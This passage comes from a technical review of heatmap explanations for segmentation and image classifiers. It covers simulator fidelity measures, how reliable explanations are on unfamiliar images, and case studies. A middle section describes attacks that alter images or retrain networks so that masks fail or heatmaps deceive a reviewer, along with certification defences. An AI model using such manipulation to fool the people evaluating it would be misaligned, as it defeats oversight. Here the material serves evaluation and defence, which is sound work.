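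This is good evidence that the maps respond to a real change in what the network uses, but they are not precise. They put 3.5 times as much heat on 4.9 percent of the frame as its area would predict, which is about 17 percent of the total. The other 83 percent lay elsewhere, although this copy's output hardly changed with the road. The second copy, which used the road like the original, still had a DFF of 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ from the original. The average steering DFF between real and generated images was not much higher, at about 2.4 to 3.6 × 10⁻⁴. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because the control compares two networks on one image and the benchmark compares one network on two images.

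The researchers tried and failed to construct a similar control for the two segmentation networks, so there is no direct proof that DFF detects a change of evidence in segmentation when the outputs match. In a simpler test, they added a visible cue to the simulated images, and DFF rose with the strength of the cue for all three networks. But they acknowledge that almost any change to an image raises DFF. Randomising the weights substantially changed the steering maps and made the segmentation maps nearly uniform, so the maps depend on what the networks have learned.

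### Training generators to match the evidence

If DFF identifies what is wrong with a simulated image, developers should be able to use it to improve the simulator. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2025) reported some success with this in *Quantifying Fidelity*. They trained a small network to adjust a generator's settings, such as its random seed, contrast and blur, so that the outputs and decisive maps matched those for the real image. On held-out pairs, DFF fell by 0.064 for steering, 0.025 for drivable area and 0.008 for lane lines, and the outputs also agreed better. The lane-line reduction is tiny compared with 0.58, the threshold below which 90 percent of the calibration pairs fell.

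The 2026 study did not reproduce the improvement. Its generators retrained all their adjustable weights with the matching goal included. The table shows the average DFF for the baseline and for the generators trained to suit each network, in units of 10⁻⁵:

| Network | Baseline | Matching outputs | Matching decisive maps | Matching concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 23.8 | 36.4 | 33.6 | 33.6 |
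| Drivable area | 15.0 | 14.9 | 15.6 | 14.3 |
| Lane lines | 1.27 | 1.33 | 1.37 | 1.34 |

For all three networks, the generator trained to match decisive maps had a higher average DFF than the baseline, though sometimes only slightly. None of the nine specialised generators was significantly better than the baseline on either distance. With 96 pairs, the study could have missed a small benefit, and Safaei and colleagues describe the result as a null finding with limited power.

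The researchers give two possible reasons for the different outcomes. Retraining a whole generator may be harder than adjusting a few settings, and the new benchmark is stricter. The explanation method also changed. In 2025, they computed decisive maps by masking parts of the image and filling them with plausible content, while in 2026 they altered pixels directly. To save computation, they trained the 2026 generators with a shorter search and a larger target change than they used in the final evaluation. A generator could therefore have learned to match the simplified training maps but not the maps used to score it.

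Developers would also take different advice from the concept summaries in different studies. *C-DFF* compared KITTI with Virtual KITTI and found that poles were more decisive in the simulated images for both segmentation networks. In the later benchmark with generated images, poles became less decisive on average. Both findings may be correct for their own images, but a developer can't assume that a list of problem concepts from one simulator applies to another.

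### A second explanation method

To check that their results did not depend on one way of measuring evidence, Safaei and colleagues recomputed the map distances on the held-out drives with plain gradients. Output agreement and map distance were still only weakly related, but the two methods often ranked the image pairs differently. The rank correlation between the two sets of distances was 0.87 for drivable area, 0.13 for steering and 0.11 for lane lines.

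For steering and lane lines, a generator's rank on DFF therefore depends heavily on the explanation method, and Safaei and colleagues advise against using DFF to rank generators for these two networks. One of their own results supports this advice, since the generator with the best average C-DFF on lane lines was one of the three whose pictures had visibly failed.

Disagreement of this kind is common. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six explanation methods in which the median rank correlations were below 0.5. It argues that disagreement reveals little unless the methods measure the same quantity. A gradient measures the effect of an infinitesimal change, while a decisive map records a finite change under a penalty, so they can disagree even when both are correct. This does little to help someone choose a simulator, because the choice would still depend on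 a technical preference between explanation methods.

The high agreement for drivable area does not prove that the methods are accurate either. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which studies flood detection from radar images, warns that methods can agree and still be wrong. For drivable area, DFF mostly reflects changes in the strength of the map, so both methods may have detected only that the network was more sensitive to some images than to others, without showing that its evidence had moved.

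### Explanations of classifiers on unfamiliar images

Comparing a real and a simulated scene assumes that the explanation is about equally good on both. Researchers have examined this assumption mainly in classifiers. Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts*, took a classifier for bird species and explained its predictions on familiar and unfamiliar images. The table shows insertion and deletion scores for an existing method that selects the most important regions of an image:

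| Test images | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Same bird collection as in training | 0.725 | 0.027 |
| Another bird collection | 0.523 | 0.017 |
| Original birds with noise and distortions | 0.368 | 0.018 |
| Objects other than animals | 0.311 | 0.026 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that explanations become much less reliable on unfamiliar images. The insertion scores fit this conclusion, but the deletion scores do not, since they stay about the same or improve.

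Lower classifier confidence in unfamiliar images would be a simpler explanation for both columns. The insertion and deletion scores both average the predicted class probability over the steps of the test. Suppose the probability rises evenly from 0 to its final value during insertion. If the classifier gives the complete image a probability of 0.9, the insertion score is 0.45. If it gives an unfamiliar image 0.5, the score is 0.25, even though the explanation ranked the regions equally well. Lower confidence also reduces the deletion score, which counts as an improvement. Dividing each score by the probability for the complete image, as Sakib and colleagues do with their deletion drop in segmentation, would remove much of this effect.

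Gupta and colleagues also propose a remedy: adding random noise to the network's weights and favoring regions where the response stays steady. This raised the insertion score on the second bird collection from 0.523 to 0.556. On an object detector, it improved insertion scores but usually made deletion scores worse.

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested whether a heatmap can warn the user that a prediction on unfamiliar images is wrong. They used two networks that detect diseases in chest X-rays, both trained on images from the NIH Clinical Center in the USA. They examined 303,768 decisions per network at that hospital, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi.

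For each decision, they divided the share of heat inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest fills. A value of 1 means that the heat is spread evenly. They then tested whether this ratio separates correct positive findings from false ones, using AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The results for the convolutional network, with Grad-CAM maps, were:

| Hospital | Heat in the chest | Confidence | Change from adding heat to a confidence-based detector |
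|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |

At the NIH hospital, predictions whose heatmaps showed more heat in the chest were wrong slightly more often than others of equal confidence, but in Hanoi they were right more often. A detector that the researchers had tuned at the NIH hospital therefore treated heat in the chest as a sign of error in Hanoi, where it was the opposite. Chapagai and colleagues attribute much of this reversal to a different mix of findings. For the other network, a transformer, the heatmaps made almost no difference at any of the hospitals.

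Their measure is too coarse to expose a classifier that detects a collapsed lung by its drainage tube, because the heatmap would still mostly highlight the chest. The study does rule out the common assumption that a heatmap in the right part of the body makes a prediction more trustworthy. The three explanation methods also disagreed in some cases. For the transformer, Grad-CAM's ratios had rank correlations of only 0.08 to 0.22 with those of LIME and SHAP, which are based on other principles.

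Heatmaps may be more useful for forming a hypothesis about a group of errors. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) examines why one network was better than another at finding collapsed lungs in familiar X-rays but worse at a new hospital. In 15 of 18 confident and correct predictions at the new hospital, the first network's Grad-CAM map was concentrated on the upper right lung. This suggests the network had learned where collapses usually occurred in its training data. The paper treats the maps only as suggestive evidence. The obvious next step would be to compare the network's accuracy on collapses in the upper right lung with its accuracy on collapses elsewhere in the lungs.

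### The nearest study of segmentation networks

No study appears to have set out to measure how explanation quality changes for segmentation networks as the images become less familiar. The nearest evidence is a by-product of *Aggregated Attributions for Explanatory Analysis of 3D Segmentation Models*, which tested explanations of a transformer-based network that outlines organs in CT scans. The researchers used 32 scans from the public collection on which the network had trained, and 127 from a different source, a private hospital collection. They removed random parts of each scan and computed the correlation between the heat that a map had assigned to those parts and the resulting fall in the score:

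| Method | Public collection | Private collection |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.383 | 0.411 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.331 | 0.309 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.213 | 0.248 |
| KernelSHAP, one region per organ | 0.158 | 0.040 |

The gradient methods were about as faithful on the new scans as on the familiar ones. KernelSHAP, which removes many combinations of whole regions, was weak on the familiar scans and close to useless on the new ones. This comparison uses a correlation, which does not fall merely because the network is less confident, so it avoids the main problem with the insertion scores for birds. But the results varied widely between scans and organs, and the two collections differ in their patients as well as their images. The researchers also replaced the removed parts with zeros, which makes any scan unfamiliar to the network.

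More encouragingly, the same study found that unusual explanations carried some information about poor masks. The researchers recorded how much of the heat for each organ fell on every other organ, and trained an outlier detector on these profiles. On the public test scans, the average outlier score was significantly related to the Dice score. The study did not compare the outlier scores with the network's own confidence, a comparison in which the chest X-ray heatmaps added nothing.

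## Deliberate attacks on explanations

An attacker can deceive the evaluator by altering either the images or the network, and either change may barely affect the network's accuracy. None of the studies described so far involved an attempt to deceive the evaluator.

### Attacks on the mask

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image that people barely notice, optimised to make a network fail. In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation*, Fischer, Kumar and colleagues (2017) changed each colour value in Cityscapes street scenes by at most about 10 of 255 brightness steps. The network then gave more than 85 percent of the pedestrian pixels another label, while over 97 percent of the background kept its labels. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017) found a single noise pattern that worked on images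 they had not used to create it. It hid 92 percent of the pedestrian pixels and preserved 86 percent of the background. The attacker has to control the digital image; putting up a poster in the street is not enough.

Newer networks are still vulnerable. *TsallisPGD* (Matyasko, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reduced the pixel accuracy of a standard network on Cityscapes from 95.3 percent to zero with changes of a single brightness step. Another network, trained on attacked images, kept 88.7 percent accuracy on Pascal VOC under changes of 4 steps but only 30.7 percent under changes of 12. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) tested 76 segmentation models and found that attacks of 8 steps made almost all of them fail completely. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that attacks can also fool SAM 3, whether the prompt is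 a point, a box or text.

### Attacks on the heatmap

An attacker can also change the explanation without changing the mask. In the tram example, an altered image could make the heatmap highlight the vehicle instead of the rails. The reviewer would then see a correct mask and a reassuring heatmap, and might approve a network that relies on the rails.

A small example shows why this is possible with gradient maps. Let the region score be the larger of two pixel values, which a network with ReLU units can compute. If the pixels are 0.50 and 0.49, the score is 0.50, and its gradient is 1 for the first pixel and 0 for the second. Raising the second pixel to 0.51 changes the score by only 0.01, but the gradient becomes 0 for the first pixel and 1 for the second. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the general case. The output of a ReLU network consists of linear pieces that join without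 gaps, so it changes gradually, but the gradient is constant within each piece and jumps where the pieces meet.

Researchers have demonstrated deliberate attacks on the explanations of image classifiers since 2019. Some need very little access to the model. *eXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) uses only a classifier's predictions and explanations, and substantially changes the explanations in a single step while keeping the predicted class. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) similarly attacks CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and steers its heatmaps towards a chosen target.

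### Peaches and drone photographs

Gipiškis extended this work to segmentation with two sets of images. A maker of fruit-processing machines supplied 752 photographs of peaches, in which a U-Net had to find the line for cutting the fruit. The other set contained 400 drone photographs with 20 classes, such as people, cars and vegetation. The U-Nets reached mean Dice scores of 0.778 and 0.693. The explanations were plain gradient maps.

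The first experiment tested how attacks on the mask affected the heatmap. For 25 peaches, Gipiškis shifted the predicted cutting line up, down, left or right one pixel at a time, without moving the photograph, and used each shifted line as the target of an attack. A shift of a few pixels leaves the shape and area of the mask unchanged, so an operator could easily overlook it, although the machine would cut in the wrong place.

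Gipiškis compared the heatmaps before and after each attack using the structural similarity index (SSIM):

SSIM(A, B) = (2μ_A μ_B + C_1)(2σ_AB + C_2) / ((μ_A² + μ_B² + C_1)(σ_A² + σ_B² + C_2))

Here μ is the mean of a map, σ² is its variance, and σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps. The small constants C_1 and C_2 prevent division by zero. Identical maps score 1. If two maps have the same mean and variance, SSIM is roughly their correlation, so a score of 0.2 indicates a weak resemblance.

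Most scores were between 0.1 and 0.3, and they tended to fall as the target moved further away. They were much higher when Gipiškis first reduced the maps to two values with a threshold. One likely reason is that thresholding leaves large areas blank in both maps, and blank areas count as identical.

The attack was meant to change the mask, and a faithful heatmap should change with it, so these low scores do not show that the explanations failed. There is also no comparison with random noise of the same strength, which might alter a plain gradient map considerably too. High scores are equally ambiguous. In one drone photograph, the attack hardly changed the image, and the maps stayed similar for every target position, which Gipiškis interprets as a sign that the attack failed. An operator could not use the scores to detect an attack, because computing them requires the heatmap of the original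 image.

### Making one heatmap look like another

In the second experiment, the attack aimed to make the heatmap resemble a chosen one while keeping the image and the network's output the same. In one drone photograph, Gipiškis made the heatmap for "vegetation" resemble the heatmap for "person", with only a small change in the mask. In the peach set, the attack made the heatmap for one fruit's cutting line resemble the heatmap for another's.

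This took longer than similar attacks on classifiers, and without the third aim the image often became visibly distorted. To measure how much each aim contributed, Gipiškis ran the attack on 30 randomly selected images with different combinations. The table shows the mean squared errors, with the unit for each column in its heading:

| Aims included | Peach: map vs target (10⁻⁹) | Peach: output change (10⁻⁴) | Peach: image change (10⁻⁶) | Drone: map vs target (10⁻¹⁰) | Drone: output change (10⁻⁵) | Drone: image change (10⁻⁶) |
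|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map only | 3.73 | 69.1 | 6.28 | 3.15 | 358 | 570 |
| Map and output | 3.74 | 1.03 | 6.79 | 4.82 | 2.51 | 70.1 |
| Map and image | 3.69 | 62.9 | 2.03 | 4.05 | 5.05 | 19.0 |
| All three | 3.79 | 1.07 | 1.98 | 5.59 | 1.15 | 6.22 |

For the peaches, concealing the attack left the map practically as close to its target. With all three aims, the output changed about 65 times less than with the first aim alone, and the image about three times less. For the drone photographs, concealment raised the error between the map and its target by 77 percent.

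The table doesn't include the attack's success rate. It also omits the distance between each map and its target before the attack, so a reader can't tell whether an error of 3.79 × 10⁻⁹ is a close match or hardly an improvement. The dissertation concludes that an attacker can generate "arbitrary explanations", but the evidence is a few successful examples and the averages in the table, all for plain gradient maps on U-Nets. The examples do show that such attacks are possible in segmentation.

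The changes to the images were also tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the typical change in the peach images was about a third of one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit file. Saving the altered images in that format would round many of the changes away, so the attack might no longer work. Gipiškis doesn't report testing this.

### Altering the network instead

A supplier who controls a network's training can manipulate its explanations to impress a reviewer without tampering with images. In *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023) further trained a chest X-ray classifier on 668 images in which radiologists had outlined the signs of disease. One version learned to produce Grad-CAM heatmaps that matched the outlines, and another learned to produce heatmaps that avoided them.

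The table shows the results for atelectasis, in which part of a lung loses its air, and for an enlarged cardiomediastinum, a widening of the area around the heart. AUC is the same measure as AUROC. The hit rate is the share of heatmaps whose highest point lies inside the radiologists' outline:

| Version of the network | Atelectasis: AUC | Atelectasis: hit rate | Cardiomediastinum: AUC | Cardiomediastinum: hit rate |
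|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Trained to match the outlines | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Trained to avoid the outlines | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.00 |

For the cardiomediastinum, two networks with the same AUC have Grad-CAM hit rates of 0.93 and 0.00, so the hit rate can't depend on Grad-CAM alone. Baniecki and colleagues use this result to dispute an earlier benchmark study, which concluded that heatmaps were unreliable because they agreed poorly with radiologists' outlines. The heatmaps may have been accurate, and the classifiers may have relied on the wrong regions.

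Their results do not show what the extra training changed. The first version may have learned to use the diseased area, which would make its heatmaps faithful, or it may diagnose as before and only produce better-looking maps. Covering the outlined area and comparing how far the two networks' scores fall would help distinguish these possibilities, but the study does not include this test. The forest network described earlier is a reason to suspect the second possibility, because training its attention map to match the mask did not make the map faithful.

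Baniecki and colleagues then repeated the experiment with three networks and four explanation methods, and measured how much the share of heat inside the outline differed between the best and worst cases. The gap was largest, at 0.174, for SmoothGrad on a Swin transformer, where the two versions had AUCs of 0.724 and 0.723. On average, the gap was larger for SmoothGrad than for the plain gradient. So a method that gives steady maps when the image changes slightly can be easier to manipulate through training. The gaps for LRP were close to zero, but the extra training worked poorly with that method, so this doesn't show that LRP resists manipulation.

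*DiffGradCAM* (2025) deliberately trains classifiers to produce misleading heatmaps that point to the edges of the image, and proposes a defence that explains the full decision instead of a single class score. Explanation methods that probe the network with altered inputs are also vulnerable. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a model that discriminated between people on real data while LIME and KernelSHAP gave explanations that hid this. In principle, a segmentation network could learn to behave differently whenever part of the image is grey, which would defeat an occlusion test.

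### A guarantee for each pixel

One reply to attacks on images is to prove that small changes cannot alter the map. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, do this with a method that works for any heatmap:

1. They choose a percentage K and label the top K percent of the pixels in a heatmap "important" and the rest "unimportant".
2. They add random noise to the image and compute the labels again, 100 times in all.
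3. Each noisy copy casts one vote per pixel. If they can be confident that more than 75 percent of all possible noisy copies would agree on a pixel's label, they certify it. Otherwise the method abstains for that pixel.

For example, a wheel pixel that is important in 99 of the 100 copies is certified, while a road pixel that is important in 60 is not.

The votes lead to a guarantee because a small change to the image only slightly shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies around it. Let p be the true share of votes for a label, σ the strength of the noise and d the size of the attacker's change, measured as the square root of the sum of all squared changes in colour values. The share after the change is at least

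Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.75 and σ = 0.15, a change of d = 0.05 can lower the share to 0.63 at worst, and a change of about 0.10 can lower it to one half. Below that size, the majority cannot switch. The guaranteed radius for a required share τ is therefore

R = σ Φ⁻¹(τ) = 0.15 × 0.674 ≈ 0.10

The guarantee holds with 99.9 percent confidence, because 100 votes only estimate the true share. The number of votes also limits how strict the test can be. When Anani and colleagues raised the required share to 95 percent, they could certify nothing, because even a unanimous vote was not enough. A pixel with a true share of 95 percent would get all 100 votes 0.6 percent of the time, which is more than the permitted error of 0.1 percent.

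A radius of 0.10 is small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the guarantee covers a change of 25 brightness steps to one colour value, or of less than a tenth of a step to every value in a 224 × 224 image. On the same scale, the average change in Gipiškis's peach attacks is about 0.47, so even those barely visible changes would fall outside the guarantee. More noise gives a larger radius but makes the network less accurate and the maps less stable, and most methods then certify fewer pixels.

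### Which heatmaps can be certified

Anani and colleagues tested 12 explanation methods on 100 ImageNet photographs and five classifiers, including one transformer. For maps computed at the input, RISE had the most certified pixels, followed by LRP. The plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation, integrated gradients and the product of gradient and input had almost none. All the methods did better when applied to the last layer.

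They also used grids of four photographs from different classes to check whether the certified pixels were in the right place. A good map for one class should mark only the photograph that shows it. With K at 10 percent, RISE, LRP and occlusion were almost perfect. But a certificate proves only that a map is stable. At the last layer of the convolutional networks, the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation had the highest certification rates but located the right photograph no better than chance. Their maps were nearly constant grid patterns, which noise could hardly change. These maps also did well in a deletion test, probably because removing pixels in a grid pattern disrupts the network wherever the object is.

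Although the method treats a heatmap as a kind of segmentation, all five networks were classifiers. It should be possible to apply the method to a segmentation network, since the proof doesn't depend on how the map is computed. The evaluator would have to keep the target region R fixed, because a region taken from each noisy prediction would change from copy to copy. The amount of computation is another obstacle, since RISE used 6,000 masks per map, and 100 noisy copies would therefore require 600,000 runs of the network for a single image and class.

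*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) describes recent certificates for segmentation masks. These do not protect the explanation, since an attack on the heatmap leaves the mask unchanged. *Certified Circuits* (2026) applies randomized smoothing to another kind of explanation, the search for the parts of a network that perform a task. It certifies that small edits to the set of example inputs do not change which parts the search selects.

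None of these certificates protects against a dishonest supplier. If a network has been trained to produce misleading heatmaps, the heatmaps may be misleading in the same way for every noisy copy of an input, and would then be certified.

### What a reviewer can rely on

An attack shows the worst that a change of a given size can do. An optimiser has to search over more than a hundred thousand colour values to find that change, so fog or a new camera is very unlikely to produce it by chance. The attacks are therefore weak evidence of how often heatmaps mislead on natural images. Developers debugging their own networks can still use heatmaps to look for likely causes of errors, subject to the usual doubts about faithfulness.

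When a supplier needs a reviewer's approval, the reviewer should not rely on heatmaps alone, because Baniecki's networks show that good heatmaps and good accuracy together do not prove that a network uses the right evidence. A second explanation method may not help much. Gipiškis cites one study in which manipulated explanations carried over from one method to another, but also a study in which they mostly did not.

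A reviewer can make deception harder by choosing the images and computing the heatmaps independently, but neither step helps if the network has been trained to produce misleading heatmaps. It is safer to test the suspected cue directly, as with the buses on rails, as long as the supplier does not see the test images beforehand.

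## Case studies in medicine, materials testing and driving

In applied papers, researchers usually build a network for one task and add heatmaps to argue that people can trust it. A weak test can make these heatmaps look like strong evidence, even when no one intends to deceive.

### Skin lesions

An accurate outline of a mole helps a dermatologist judge its asymmetry and border. To produce such outlines, Channa, Khan and colleagues (2026) adapted MedSAM in *PEFT-MedSAM*. MedSAM is a version of Segment Anything trained on more than 1.5 million pairs of medical images and masks. They retrained only the mask decoder, which holds 4.3 percent of the weights, on 2,075 skin photographs. On 519 other photographs, the adapted model reached a Dice score of 0.941, compared with 0.872 for a U-Net they trained from scratch.

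Channa and colleagues checked their heatmaps with the pointing test, which a heatmap passes if its highest point lies inside the hand-drawn outline of the lesion. Grad-CAM passed in 510 of the 519 photographs (98.27 percent). They take this as objective evidence that the network relies on the lesion and not on hair, gel or ruler marks.

However, these heatmaps explain the U-Net, not the adapted MedSAM. In initial experiments, the adapted model did significantly worse on the pointing test. The paper does not report its score, but suggests that it did worse because its transformer spreads attention over many patches. The paper nevertheless attributes the 98.27 percent to the adapted model when comparing it with other published methods.

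A heatmap describes how one set of trained weights processes an image, so a result for a stand-in model does not carry over to the model it replaces. The U-Net and MedSAM differ in architecture, training data and inputs, and they produce different masks. Even networks that produce identical masks can use different evidence, as the two tram networks did. The poor result for MedSAM does not prove that the model is faulty, because Grad-CAM may work badly on its transformer, or the model may make legitimate use of the skin around the lesion.

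The pointing test is also easy to pass with a map that resembles the mask. Channa and colleagues took their maps from the U-Net's decoder, and near the end of the decoder Grad-CAM largely reproduces the network's output. If 80 percent of a predicted mask lies inside the true lesion, a random pixel from the mask passes 80 percent of the time, and the most confident pixel should pass more often because it is usually well away from the outline. The paper does not compare the maps with the predicted mask or with the centre of the photograph, where most lesions lie in a commonly used skin collection. The test also checks only one pixel, so most of the heat could fall on a ruler without affecting the result. Erasing the ruler and checking whether the mask changes would be a more direct test.

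MedSAM, unlike the U-Net, also received a box around each lesion as a prompt. The researchers computed these boxes from the true masks, adding five pixels on each side. An upright ellipse fills 79 percent of the smallest box around it, so a model that just filled that box would have a Dice score of 0.88. Channa and colleagues acknowledge that boxes drawn by clinicians would be less exact. Using boxes computed from the true masks also weakens their test on 200 photographs from a Portuguese hospital, where the adapted model scored 0.947. They report no pointing results for those photographs.

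### Foot ulcers

Asare, Sagoe and colleagues (2025), in *TransUNet-GradCAM*, tested explanations on the network they were proposing, a U-Net with a small transformer at its bottleneck that outlines foot ulcers in people with diabetes. Its average Dice score over five training runs was 0.80. They compared Grad-CAM with attention rollout on 200 validation images:

| Measure | Grad-CAM | Attention rollout |
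|---|---|---|
| Share of heat inside the wound | 0.871 | 0.102 |
| Share of images that pass the pointing test | 0.959 | 0.866 |
| Insertion score minus deletion score | −0.116 | −0.069 |

The measure in the last row combines a deletion and an insertion test on the predicted wound probability. The paper treats a value closer to zero as more faithful. Attention rollout was more faithful by this measure (p = 0.038), although much less of its heat lay in the wound. The paper concludes that the two methods complement each other.

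The table illustrates well that localisation and faithfulness can disagree, but it is weak evidence that rollout is faithful. The difference is only 0.15 standard deviations. A good map should have a high insertion score and a low deletion score, so the insertion score minus the deletion score should be positive, but it is negative for both methods. If both tests run through all the pixels and fill the gaps in the same way, both methods are worse than chance. Even a random ranking should then average zero, because removing a random 30 percent of the pixels leaves the same kind of image as restoring a random 70 percent. If the tests cover only the highest-ranked pixels, negative values are less surprising, since most of the image is still missing at the end of the insertion test.

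Rollout also describes only the transformer. When Asare and colleagues trained the network without the transformer, accuracy did not fall (the Dice score was 0.81). They say they keep it partly for interpretability. The full network may still use its transformer, but much of the information about the wound could pass through the convolutional skip connections, which rollout leaves out.

They then ran the network, without retraining, on images from two outside sources:

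| Images | Number | Dice | Predicted wound pixels that were correct | True wound pixels found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation images | 200 | 0.80 | 81% | 85% |
| AZH wound centre | 278 | 0.75 | 86% | 70% |
| Medetec collection | 8 | 0.52 | 99% | 38% |

The network transferred fairly well to the AZH images and poorly to the Medetec images, though eight images are too few for a reliable estimate. Asare and colleagues withdrew the claim of robust transfer made in an earlier version of the paper.

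There is no evidence that the explanations indicated the poor result. The paper shows heatmaps for some of the outside images but does not score them. Scores on the usual localisation measures might even have been good. On the Medetec images, the network missed most of the wound area, but nearly everything it marked was wound. A Grad-CAM map that followed this mask would lie almost entirely inside the wound and pass the pointing test.

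The network's own uncertainty was no substitute. On the validation images, it had practically no correlation with the Dice score (r = 0.029).

### Crack tips in metal

To measure how fast a crack grows in a metal sheet, engineers need to know exactly where its tip is. Cameras record how each point of the surface moves under load, and a U-Net finds the tip in the resulting displacement field. Talies and colleagues found that CAM variants disagreed much more on such a network than they usually do on classifiers, and they suspect that skip connections are partly responsible. They compared their results with published ones for classifiers, so they did not measure how much larger the disagreement is.

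They also used explanations to change the network. An ordinary U-Net's heatmap followed the crack, where the measurements often contain artefacts. Another network's heatmap highlighted the area ahead of the tip, where theory predicts high stress. Talies and colleagues therefore trained U-Nets to produce heatmaps that resemble the stress field. This is explanation-guided training, and it adds a second term to the loss:

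L = L_Dice + λ · (1 − cos(A, A*))

Here A is the network's heatmap, computed with the Grad-CAM++ variant, and A* is the target map. The cosine similarity cos(A, A*) is 1 when the two maps have the same pattern, regardless of their overall strength. The researchers set the weight λ to 2. For the first 30 of 400 passes through the data, they used only the Dice term, because an untrained network has no meaningful heatmap to correct.

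They derived two targets from the standard formula for stress around a crack tip. The binary target is 1 where the stress exceeds a threshold and 0 elsewhere, while the gradual target fades out. As controls, they used two misleading targets in the corners of the field, and also trained networks without any target. Each row of the table averages ten networks:

| Target map | Validation loss | Single-patch rate, distant specimen | Deletion score before guidance | Deletion score after guidance |
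|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary stress | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Gradual stress | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Misleading, one corner | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Misleading, two corners | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| None | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Lower values are better for the validation loss and the deletion score. Both stress targets reduced the validation loss, but the validation data came from the other side of the metal specimen used for training.

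On a new specimen fairly similar to the training specimen, all five groups did about equally well. On a less similar one, only the binary target helped, and networks with the gradual target did worse than unguided ones. Pooled together, the two stress targets showed no reliable advantage over unguided training (p = 0.38). The paper's claim that physically guided networks are markedly more robust therefore holds for only one of the two targets.

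The outside specimens also had no labels, so the researchers could not measure accuracy on them. They instead report what they call reliability, the share of predictions that consist of exactly one connected patch, so a single patch in the wrong place counts as a success. The binary target made the output more plausible on the distant specimen, but it is unknown whether the output located the tip more accurately.

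Guidance towards the stress field improved the maps' deletion scores, which mask-based training of the forest network had not done. This suggests that the networks had come to depend more on the highlighted areas. Guidance towards the corners made the maps less faithful, but the validation loss was no worse than without guidance, so a reviewer looking only at the loss would not have noticed that the heatmaps had been steered to an arbitrary place.

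### Hyperspectral driving images

Different materials can look the same to an ordinary colour camera, which records only three values per pixel. In *Reliable Explainability of Deep Learning Spatial-Spectral Classifiers for Improved Semantic Segmentation*, Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2025) used a camera that records 25 bands of mostly near-infrared light. They trained U-Nets on 1, 3 or all 25 bands of street scenes, planning to compare the networks' heatmaps to find out what the extra bands contribute.

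Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues decided that CAM heatmaps were unsuitable because they are not conservative, meaning that their values do not reliably add up to the score they explain. They show that Seg-Grad-CAM, Score-CAM and the pooled form of Seg-XRes-CAM all lack this property. In the numerical example from the second section, where the region score was 10, the Seg-XRes-CAM map adds up to 10, but the Seg-Grad-CAM map adds up to 4 because averaging the gradients and cutting off negative values changes the total. When maps are not conservative, a value of 3 in one network's map need not mean the same as a value of 3 in another's.

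They argue that even the cell-by-cell product of gradient and activation fails in a U-Net, because of its max-pooling and concatenation layers. This seems too strict. Both operations are linear as long as max-pooling selects the same pixels, so the product would miss only the part of the score that comes from the network's constant terms. As with LRP, conservativeness also doesn't guarantee faithfulness. The objection is therefore a good reason not to compare CAM values between networks, but it doesn't prove that the maps are wrong about a single network.

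The researchers inspected the 32 feature maps from which the last layer computes its logits, and the weights for each class, instead of using heatmaps. This shows exactly how the last step works, but not where the information in the feature maps came from. They also looked at an early layer that detects edges and passes its output to the decoder through a skip connection. They compared the three networks by matching feature maps whose class weights had the highest correlation. With only five classes, each correlation is computed from five pairs of weights, so some of the matches could be due to chance.

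The 25-band network used spectral normalisation, which divides each band's value by the sum of all 25 bands at that pixel. In an invented three-band example, a leaf measures 60, 30 and 10 in the sun and 12, 6 and 2 in the shade. After normalisation, both become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the shadow disappears. But white paint at 80, 80 and 80 and grey asphalt at 20, 20 and 20 also become identical, and the edge between them is lost.

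The feature maps fit this explanation. In the 25-band network, they were more even across sunlit and shaded vegetation, but edges were noisier, especially those of zebra crossings and curved road markings. The IoU on test images, in percent, shows a similar trade-off:

| Bands | Road | Road markings | Vegetation | Sky | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.8 | 91.0 | 89.3 | 91.9 | 70.3 |
| 3 | 98.5 | 93.2 | 91.9 | 92.9 | 77.2 |
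| 25, normalised | 98.1 | 89.3 | 94.1 | 92.0 | 80.9 |

The 3-band and 25-band networks have almost the same mean IoU (90.7 and 90.9), but the 25-band network is clearly worse at segmenting road markings, which a vehicle needs to stay in its lane. The feature maps suggest a plausible reason for this and a remedy, such as giving the network the overall brightness as an extra input.

However, some of the differences could come from the number of bands rather than normalisation, because the networks with 1 and 3 bands did not use it. A 25-band network without normalisation would be the right comparison for the feature maps. The claim of greater robustness to changing light rests on selected images. Measuring IoU separately in sunlit and shaded areas would test it directly.

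### Explanations as predictors of failure on outside data

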